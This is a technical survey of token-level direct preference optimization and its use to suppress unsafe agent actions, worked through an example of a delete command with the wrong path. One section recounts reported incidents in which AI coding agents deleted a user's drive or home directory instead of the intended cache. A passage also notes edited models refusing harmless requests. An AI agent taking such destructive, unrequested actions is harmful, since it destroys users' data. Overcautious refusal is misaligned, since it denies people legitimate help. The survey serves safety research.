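# Token-level direct preference objectives and their use for localized safety edits

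## Preference training and the few tokens that make an action unsafe

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, so that the model becomes more likely to write the better response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method of training on human judgements. DPO scores each response as a whole, which is coarse when the response is an action, because a command that deletes files can be right in every character except the path. Since 2024, researchers have proposed many variants that work on single tokens, the small units in which a model writes. Some are meant to suppress a dangerous action without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

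### Tokens, policies and preference pairs

A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token in that vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so any loss built on the log-probability of a response is also a sum over its tokens.

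*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of training: pretraining on trillions of tokens of text, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences or on checkable results. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reinforce every token equally, whatever its quality. RLHF then fits a separate reward model to human comparisons and trains the language model to score well on it. The common version requires holding four models in memory at once.

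DPO needs two models. The policy is the model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the fine-tuned model before DPO starts, and serves as the baseline for measuring changes in the policy. The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons, DPO needs an assumption about where they come from. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and the probability of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

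$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90 per cent.

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the reward through the policy:

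$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term drops out of the gap. Let $h(y)$ stand for the log-ratio of a response: the log of its probability under the policy in training, minus the log of its probability under the reference model. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in the data:

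$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The gradient of direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model because it computes the reward from the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of a reference model.

The constant $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to fit a preference pair. Suppose the policy is to assign a 90 per cent probability to the chosen response being preferred. With $\beta=0.5$, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must grow to 81 times its value under the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, it must grow to about 3.5 billion times that value. The loss therefore flattens out after a smaller change when $\beta$ is larger. Before the first update, the policy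 and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio between them is zero and each pair has the same loss, $\log 2$.

Each of the two log-ratios in the loss is a sum of token log-ratios. A token's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, given the same context. Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives the token's implicit reward. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, write the loss in this form and object that it weights every token equally, as if all tokens were equally reliable evidence of quality. An objective that scores a whole response this way is called a sequence-level objective. The label in a preference pair applies to the whole response and does not identify which tokens are responsible for it.

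### A delete command with the wrong path

On 27 November 2025, an AI agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive. The user had asked it to clear a project's cache, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. `rmdir /s /q` is a normal way to remove a folder on Windows, but here its target was the whole drive instead of the project's cache.

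A reduced version of this case makes a good test for everything that follows. A user, Ana, asks an agent to clear her build cache. The agent writes a few lines of reasoning and then a tool call, a piece of structured text that another program executes. The chosen response ends with the upper call and the rejected response with the lower one:

```
{"tool": "delete_path", "arguments": {"path": "/tmp/build"}}
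{"tool": "delete_path", "arguments": {"path": "/home/ana"}}
```

The tool name, the JSON syntax and most of the preceding reasoning are the same in both responses. The decisive tokens, those whose replacement makes the unsafe action safe, are the few that spell the path after its first slash. Deleting something is the correct response to Ana's request, so a model should not learn from this pair to avoid `delete_path`.

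The closest published parallel comes from information extraction, where a model reads a text and returns labelled records as JSON. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) built each rejected output by making one small change to a correct one: swapping a label for a commonly confused one, dropping a record, adding a false one or misdirecting a link. Most of the pairs imitate errors that their fine-tuned model made on held-out data, and experts wrote the other 40 per cent. The chosen and rejected outputs share nearly all their field names and punctuation, and Fodeh and colleagues argue that a sequence-level loss is poorly suited to such pairs. The stakes are lower than in the example of Ana's home directory, but the pairs have the same structure. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, similarly argue that sequence-level DPO cannot precisely locate the local patterns that make an otherwise acceptable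 response unsafe.

Real accidents are often less clear-cut than the example. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB when Anthropic's Claude was testing a clean-up script, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The test correctly flagged the home directory as a dangerous target, but the clean-up step after the test deleted it because the code reused one variable name for both. The decisive token was a variable name that looked harmless and was dangerous only because of what an earlier line had stored in it. In another case from the same month, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup. The agent made that mistake before writing the command, so penalizing the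 path alone might not correct it.

### Three tests of a localized edit

A localized safety edit is training that lowers the probability of an unsafe action in its context and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Knowledge editing is similar, but it changes single facts in a trained model. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the three original measures of a successful knowledge edit as reliability, locality and generalizability, and all three also apply to Ana's case.

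Reliability measures whether the edit makes `/home/ana` less likely as the target of the delete call when Ana has asked for a clean build cache. Locality measures whether the same tokens stay available where they are harmless. The agent must still be able to list the files in `/home/ana`, save a report there, or delete the directory when an administrator has said they are closing the account. Generalization measures whether equivalent dangerous calls also become less likely, such as those that target `~`, `$HOME`, or another user's home directory, or that send `rm -rf` through a shell tool.

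When a model's facts are edited, locality usually means that answers to unrelated questions don't change. Locality is harder to achieve for a safety edit, because the cases it might wrongly change are closely related to the one it targets. They contain the same string, often in the same conversation, but with a different tool or instruction around it.

Locality and generalization conflict because a single preference pair does not show which contexts are dangerous. If the policy learns never to write `/home/ana`, it passes on reliability, but it can no longer list Ana's files and may still delete `~`. If it learns to avoid the path only after this exact prompt, harmless uses still work, but any rephrasing of the prompt can still cause the accident. The pair is consistent with both of these rules and with the one Ana needs, which is something like "delete only what the user pointed to". Training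 harder on the same pair spreads the change to more contexts, both dangerous and harmless. More varied pairs could teach the policy to distinguish them, for instance by including prompts where `/home/ana` is the right answer.

Some measurements of this pull come from knowledge editing. In a test on 500 factual edits in *KLOD* (2026), raising a setting that controls the strength of the edit increased generalization from 48.00 to 61.60, while reliability stayed at 99.60. The model's general capability was 62.11 before editing, 60.77 at the weaker setting and 57.65 at the stronger one. This is only indirect evidence for Ana's case, because general capability is a cruder measure than locality, but the change is in the expected direction.

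A safety edit can, however, remove most harmful responses with little effect on other behaviour. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) describes ToxEdit, an editing method that scored about 98 per cent on defence against varied malicious prompts and about 95 per cent on a locality measure. Among earlier methods, DINM removed harmful responses but damaged general ability, while FT-L preserved general ability but left harmful responses in place. Even ToxEdit slightly reduced some models' performance on question answering and summarization, possibly because those models had begun to refuse harmless requests. Malicious prompts are also probably easier to tell from innocent ones than bad delete calls are from good ones, so these scores may overstate what an edit to a path could achieve.

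### Three things called "token-level"

The literature uses "token-level" loosely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) groups reward-reading, drift control and token weighting under one heading. *TD-DPO* (2026) divides the field more finely, into methods that weight tokens, methods that select them, and a mixed group. For a safety edit, the useful distinction is what each method changes in the loss.

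One meaning of "token-level" concerns how a trained model is interpreted and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO with each token as a separate decision and showed that a trained model's token log-ratios can serve as rewards for single tokens. For Ana's pair, this gives a reward for each token in `/home/ana`, which may help to find the decisive tokens.

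"Token-level" can also refer to how drift from the reference model is measured. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model at every position and sum it along each response. Their loss adjusts the usual DPO margin by the difference between the two sums. Each measurement covers the whole vocabulary, so at the start of the path it registers any shift in probability, whether toward `home`, `tmp` or another token. The sum gives the position of a closing bracket the same weight as the position of the path. As *TGDPO* (2025) points out, no token-level reward guides this method. It changes how the policy may move at each position, but doesn't single out the dangerous tokens.

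Weighting is the only one of the three that directly decides which tokens the loss penalizes. Zhu and colleagues give a general form:

$$\mathcal{L}_w=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t w_t\,\delta_t\Big)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the token log-ratio at position $t$ of the chosen response minus the one at position $t$ of the rejected response, and $w_t\ge 0$ is the token weight. If every weight is one, this is ordinary DPO. If the weights are one on the path and zero elsewhere, they act as a mask, and only the path contributes to the loss. The tokens at position $t$ must correspond in the two responses. If the rejected reasoning runs two tokens longer, the formula compares part of the path with punctuation. Other methods have a similar aim. Ji and Wan, for example, keep the whole DPO loss and add a penalty on selected tokens of the rejected response.

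The formula doesn't specify how to choose the weights, so each method sets them to suit its purpose. *TIS-DPO* (2024) estimates them from two contrasting models, one biased toward high-reward tokens and the other toward low-reward ones. PORT, which is meant for data with wrong labels, reduces the weight where the policy ranks a rejected token far above its chosen counterpart, because the label may be wrong. In Ana's pair, if the policy strongly favoured `/home/ana` over `/tmp/build`, PORT would weaken the correction at the tokens where the policy most needs correcting.

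## How a sequence-level loss spreads its penalty over tokens

Training changes a model through its predictions of single tokens, and the gradient of the DPO loss shows how a label on a whole response affects those predictions. Even without token weights, most of the penalty falls on a path when it is the only difference between the two responses, but very little falls on it when two people wrote the responses independently.

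### One number per pair

Let $m=h(y_w)-h(y_l)$ be the gap between the two log-ratios, so that the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the gradient, which leaves

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

The factor in front of the brackets is a single number for the whole pair. Inside the brackets, every chosen token has a coefficient of +1 and every rejected token has a coefficient of −1. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.01 when the policy assigns a 90 per cent probability to the chosen response being preferred. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the same factor and point out that it shrinks the gradient for pairs the policy already separates well.

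Equal coefficients don't mean equal effects, though. A model first computes a raw score $z_j$, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The log-probability of a token $y$ responds to each logit as follows:

$$\frac{\partial\log p_y}{\partial z_j}=\mathbb{1}[j=y]-p_j$$

The first term is one for the token itself and zero for all others. A closing bracket with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets a push of only 0.01 on its own logit, while a token with a probability near zero gets a push close to one.

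### What cancels and what does not

If the two responses are identical up to some position, each token before it has the same context in both, so its two gradient terms are equal and cancel exactly. This holds throughout training and for a shared beginning of any length, although dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, would make the cancellation approximate. In Ana's pair, the terms cancel for the shared reasoning, the tool name `delete_path` and the JSON up to the first slash of the path. The loss therefore puts no direct pressure on the decision to delete something, which is what Ana needs.

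At the first differing token the contexts are still the same, but one response continues with `tmp` and the other with `home`. The $-p_j$ terms are equal and drop out:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\big(\log p_{\text{tmp}}-\log p_{\text{home}}\big)=\mathbb{1}[j=\text{tmp}]-\mathbb{1}[j=\text{home}]$$

The gradient raises one logit, lowers another and leaves the other logits in the vocabulary unchanged. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, find the same cancellation when they treat a response as a single prediction. They see two weaknesses for safety training: the push on the safe response fades once it is somewhat ahead of the harmful one, and nothing explicitly suppresses responses outside the pair.

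After the first difference, the gradients of identical tokens no longer fully cancel. Both calls end in the same brackets, but the model predicts them after `/tmp/build` in one and `/home/ana` in the other, so their gradients differ. The difference is usually small because brackets are predictable. But the token `ana` follows `/home/`, a context that never occurs in the chosen response, so the loss penalizes it without a competing token to raise in its place.

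Some variants of DPO, SimPO among them, divide each response's log-probability by its length so that long responses have no built-in advantage. This breaks the cancellation whenever the lengths differ. A token in the shared beginning then has the coefficient

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}$$

where the bars stand for length in tokens. Suppose the rejected call targets `~`, Ana's home directory in shorthand, and has 51 tokens in total against 54 for the chosen call. The coefficient is negative, at about 6 per cent of the weight on a chosen path token. That is little for any single token, but the 49 shared tokens together carry nearly three path tokens' worth of weight, and one of them is the tool name. The normalized loss would slightly discourage `delete_path` only because the safe path is longer to write.

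### The delete command in numbers

One way to compare pairs is to add up the absolute values of the gradient on all the logits at a position. For a token with probability $p$ and no counterpart in the same context, the total is $2(1-p)$. At the first differing token of a matched pair, the total is 2, with one unit up for the preferred token and one unit down for the rejected one. These totals omit the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is the same at every position and doesn't affect the shares.

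Ana's two calls come after 50 identical tokens. With the probabilities assumed in the second column below, the path receives 2.64 of a total push of 2.68, or about 98.5 per cent.

| Part of the matched pair | Assumed probability | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared tokens | any | 0 |
| `tmp` against `home` | any | 2.00 |
| Second slash, in both paths | 0.99 each | 0.04 |
| `build` | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| `ana` | 0.90 | 0.20 |
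| Closing brackets, in both calls | 0.99 each | 0.04 |

Suppose each call follows 200 tokens of reasoning, worded differently in the two responses. If the model gives these tokens an average probability of 0.8, each adds a push of 0.4 on average, and the 400 tokens add 160. Ten tokens of JSON, including the tool name, no longer cancel either and together add another 0.4. With a probability of 0.15 for `tmp` and 0.50 for `home`, the two paths add 3.34, so their share of the total is down to about 2 per cent.

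This comparison somewhat overstates the damage because it covers pushes on logits rather than changes to the model's weights. Over thousands of pairs, accidental differences in wording push the weights in conflicting directions and their effects partly cancel, while the effects of a mistake that recurs in the rejected responses add up. With only a handful of pairs about one dangerous command, the effects of accidental wording have much less chance to cancel.

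The single factor in front of the gradient can also shrink before the policy has learned to avoid `/home/ana`. With $\beta=0.1$, the 3.5-billion-fold change needed for a 90 per cent preference is a log-ratio gap of 22. Spread over 200 positions of reasoning, that is a gap of 0.11 at each, or a 12 per cent change in the ratio of the two token probabilities. Small changes of style could therefore produce the 90 per cent preference even if `/home/ana` were as likely as before. The factor would then have dropped to a fifth of its starting value, so further updates from the pair would be much weaker.

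A well-matched pair puts the penalty on the right tokens but makes it stronger than necessary. In the matched pair, the whole gap has to come from the path and the few tokens after it, so the loss keeps widening the gap long after the path is safe. If the first path token had to supply the whole gap, `tmp` would have to become about a billion times as likely as `home`. A larger $\beta$ makes the target more reasonable. With $\beta=0.5$, odds of about 24 to one would be enough.

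### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of `home` raises the total probability of the other tokens. Suppose the model chooses among four tokens after the first slash: `tmp`, `home`, `etc` and `var`. The `etc` directory holds system configuration files and would be at least as bad to delete as `home`, while `var` may lead to a cache. The table compares the pairwise gradient with a penalty on `home` alone, assuming that every step has the same size and the four logits can move freely.

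| Next token | Before | Pairwise, 1 step | Pairwise, 3 steps | Penalty alone, 1 step | Penalty alone, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tmp` | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| `home` | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| `etc` | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| `var` | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The pairwise gradient changes only the logits of `tmp` and `home`, so `etc` stays exactly six times as likely as `var`. The standalone penalty lowers the logit of `home` and raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability. At the first step, the upward push is 0.30 for `etc`, 0.15 for `tmp` and 0.05 for `var`. Because `etc` gains the most, its push is even larger at the next step. After three steps, the model almost never writes `/home` and writes `/etc` three times out of four. By the third step, even the safe `tmp` is losing probability.

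Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, they prove that a penalty always lowers the penalized option's probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. Whether the remaining options rise or fall depends on the starting distribution, and nearly all of them fall if one option dominates. The effect is also stronger when the penalized option was already unlikely. In a simulation with 50 options, they penalized one with a probability of about one in 100,000. The leading option rose sharply and all the others fell, including three that had been fairly likely. Those three rose when the leading option was penalized instead.

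This effect doesn't occur at the first differing token in a matched pair, because the vocabulary-wide terms cancel there, but it does occur at later rejected tokens. Lowering the probability of `ana` after `/home/` raises the probability of whatever else the model expects in that position, quite possibly another user's name. The effect is also a reason not to invent far-fetched dangerous paths as rejected examples. Penalizing a path the model would almost never write prevents very little and raises the probability of the model's current top choice, whether or not that choice is safe.

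### Bounding a standalone penalty

Some training data contain only bad outputs, with no chosen responses to pair them with. The crudest approach is gradient ascent, which increases the ordinary training loss on the bad text. It pushes $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ down equally hard however unlikely the text has become. It also has no chosen response with the same beginning to cancel the penalty on those shared tokens, so penalizing Ana's whole rejected response lowers the probability of the tool name and the reasoning as well as the path.

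An older remedy is the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$ for each unwanted token with probability $p$. Its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. When `home` has probability 0.50, the multiplier is one, so the first step is the same as the one in the table. When the probability falls to 0.04, the multiplier is also about 0.04, and the loss barely pushes the probability any lower.

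Negative preference optimization (NPO) bounds the penalty relative to the reference model instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtained it by deleting the chosen response from the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

The loss can't fall below zero, whereas the gradient-ascent loss has no lower limit. Its gradient is again the gradient-ascent one, this time multiplied by

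$$W=\frac{2\,\pi(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

The weight $W$ is one at the start and approaches zero as the policy stops producing the response. How quickly it falls depends heavily on $\beta$. When a response has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability, $W$ is 0.002 with $\beta=1$ but still 0.67 with $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent. For a logistic regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

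"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tests NPO on unlearning, where a model should behave as if it had never seen certain data. The TOFU benchmark has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and the task is to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget some of them. When removing 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent forgot best at the sixth step, then deteriorated drastically. When removing 10 per cent, only NPO with an added loss on the data to be kept achieved meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's general ability.

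When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the model gave fluent answers that followed the usual template but had wrong details. That counts as success in unlearning, but it is less reassuring for a safety edit, since Ana doesn't want a fluent delete call with a different wrong path. NPO limits the size of the penalty's updates but keeps the same direction as gradient ascent, so probability still moves to other responses the model already finds likely. If a safe alternative is known, using it as the chosen response lets the loss move probability toward it.

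### Why the chosen response can lose probability

With free logits, as in the four-token table, the pairwise gradient always makes `tmp` more likely, because a small step of size $\eta$ changes its log-probability by $\eta(1-p_{\text{tmp}}+p_{\text{home}})$, which is never negative. But in real DPO runs, the chosen response often becomes less likely. The loss still goes down because the rejected response's log-probability falls even more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

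*Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) gave an early explanation by analysing pairs that differ in one token. If the closing bracket has a probability of 0.99 after the safe path and 0.97 after the dangerous one, DPO pushes it up by 0.01 in the first context and down by 0.03 in the second. The contexts are so similar that the model's internal states are nearly the same, so the net effect is to make the bracket less likely in both. The paper proposed a loss called DPOP, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reported the same fall in correct tool calls after training on near-identical pairs.

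*From r to Q* attributes part of the fall in the chosen responses' probability to the usual order of training. Practitioners often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses resemble its typical outputs. The log-ratio of the policy to the reference, averaged over the reference model's own outputs, is negative whenever the two models differ, so the probability of the chosen responses should be expected to drop. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

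Razin and colleagues showed that a chosen response can become less probable during preference training even when it has no later tokens and the model has no prior fine-tuning. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with a single token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting, and it also fell in base models.

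| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability, before and at its lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, as in the last row, most of the probability went to variants of the chosen token, but when they had similar meanings, much of it went to the opposite answer.

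A model cannot set each token's logit independently, because it computes each one as the inner product of that token's unembedding vector with a hidden state that all tokens share. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, and every other token's logit rises or falls according to how well its own vector lines up with that difference. If each vector were a single number measuring negativity, with 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes", the difference, "No" minus "Never", would be −1. A step of −1 would lower the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, so "No" would gain on "Never" as intended, but it would also raise the logit of "Yes" by 2. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues proved that the same inner products determine the change.

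*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) states the condition more generally, starting from the fact that the loss specifies only the gap between the responses, not how likely each should be. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After a small step, the chosen response becomes less likely if $g_w\cdot g_l>\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and the rejected response becomes more likely if $g_w\cdot g_l>\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. Both can't happen in the same step. For a safety edit, a more likely rejected response is the worse outcome, because the dangerous response gains probability while the loss improves.

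### Which pairs cause it

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden states, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over all positions of the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\text{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-\lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. In one experiment, the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, were ranked by this score, and models were trained on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points of the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones.

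Edit distance, the measure that Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict displacement in the same test. This result seems to be weak evidence about pairs like Ana's, because UltraFeedback consists mostly of whole answers from different models and probably contains few pairs that differ by one path. But it does suggest that edit distance is a poor way to screen an ordinary dataset.

Ren and Sutherland measured where the missing probability goes during DPO. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated texts all became less likely. The probability moved to the tokens the model already ranked first at each position. The summed log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster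 than that of the chosen responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning.

Their remedy is to fine-tune on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before starting DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer improbable, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the model prepared this way lost slightly more comparisons than it won against one prepared normally. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude. Using this method for dangerous commands is risky because it first trains the model to write them, then relies on DPO to reverse that training.

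### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement matters most when a model that already refuses most harmful requests gets further training to refuse them. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from each of Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench dataset. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

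DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. As in the smaller No and Never experiment, probability moved away from the preferred refusals and some of it went to compliance.

Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates drop again. Adding a standard supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on pairs of clear refusals and clear compliance, written by other models and labelled by people, caused no displacement.

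These responses came from the models being trained, so they were not the improbable rejected examples that Ren and Sutherland regard as most harmful. Similarity between the chosen and rejected responses was enough to cause harm. This is a problem for localized edits, because the closely matched pairs that best target the penalty are similar by design. Filtering them out would remove the contrast that identifies the decisive tokens. Adding a loss on the chosen response seems the more natural fix for Ana's pair, though it also reinforces the shared beginning, including the tool name.

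### Later explanations and repairs

Researchers are still studying displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which rejected responses keep becoming less likely as DPO proceeds, which strengthens the squeezing effect of each further push. In models that handle both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes displacement to rejected responses that the model already separates easily from the preferred ones. The factor that scales the gradient shrinks for such pairs, but often not enough to stop them from affecting training.

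However, removing the penalty may weaken generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward and downward parts of DPO and finds that the downward part shapes the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs late in training. This part may be one reason DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. An edit that must also cover `~` and `$HOME` could need it.

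Researchers also disagree about what to do with similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding them. Its method, MixDPO, introduces difficult pairs through a curriculum and outperformed both DPOP and DPO with a supervised loss when training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps similar pairs, but treats them as comparison signals about a hidden objective instead of feeding them directly into a DPO-style loss.

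Other repairs change the objective for every pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO with other measures of distance from the reference model, chosen to keep both responses' probabilities from falling toward zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this drop to the lack of normalization in DPO's implicit reward, which leaves the probability of unseen responses unconstrained. It finds that displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens, and the regularization term it adds mostly corrects low-probability tokens. If that pattern holds for commands, the average log-probability of a chosen response could hide a sharp fall at one path token, so checking a safety edit would require looking at each token separately.

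## Reading a reward for each token out of a preference-trained model

The original derivation of DPO gives a meaning only to the sum of the token log-ratios over a whole response. A later derivation in *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, also gives a meaning to each token's implicit reward. The mathematics is exact, but this reward also reflects what a token makes likely later on, so the lowest reward in a dangerous command can fall on a harmless word.

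### The token-level derivation

The derivation treats generating a response as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token so far, the action is the next token $y_t$, and the new state $s_{t+1}$ is the old one with $y_t$ appended. Each action has a reward $r(s_t,y_t)$, which may be zero. The Bradley-Terry model compares two complete responses to the same prompt by their total rewards.

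The objective is the same as in RLHF. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best result still achievable from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,y)$ be the value of choosing token $y$ there. The two are linked by the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

$$V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_{y}e^{Q^*(s_t,y)/\beta}$$

$V^*$ is zero once the response has ended. Before that, the soft Bellman equation sets $V^*$ to a smoothed maximum over the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary Bellman equation would use the value of the best token. The maximum is smoothed because the KL penalty discourages putting all the probability on one token.

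The best policy follows directly:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=e^{(Q^*(s_t,y_t)-V^*(s_t))/\beta}$$

This is the softmax function with $Q^*/\beta$ as the logits. Any language model is therefore the best policy for some token reward, though perhaps a very odd one. Taking the logarithm and substituting the first equation for $Q^*$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

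When these terms are added up over a response, each intermediate $V^*$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum telescopes to

$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)-V^*(s_0)$$

The leftover $V^*(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, like the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the original derivation, and it drops out when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses. What remains is the ordinary DPO loss, so the new derivation changes how to interpret a trained model and not how to train it. (TDPO, the method of Zeng and colleagues, starts from the same chain of decisions but adds control over drift.)

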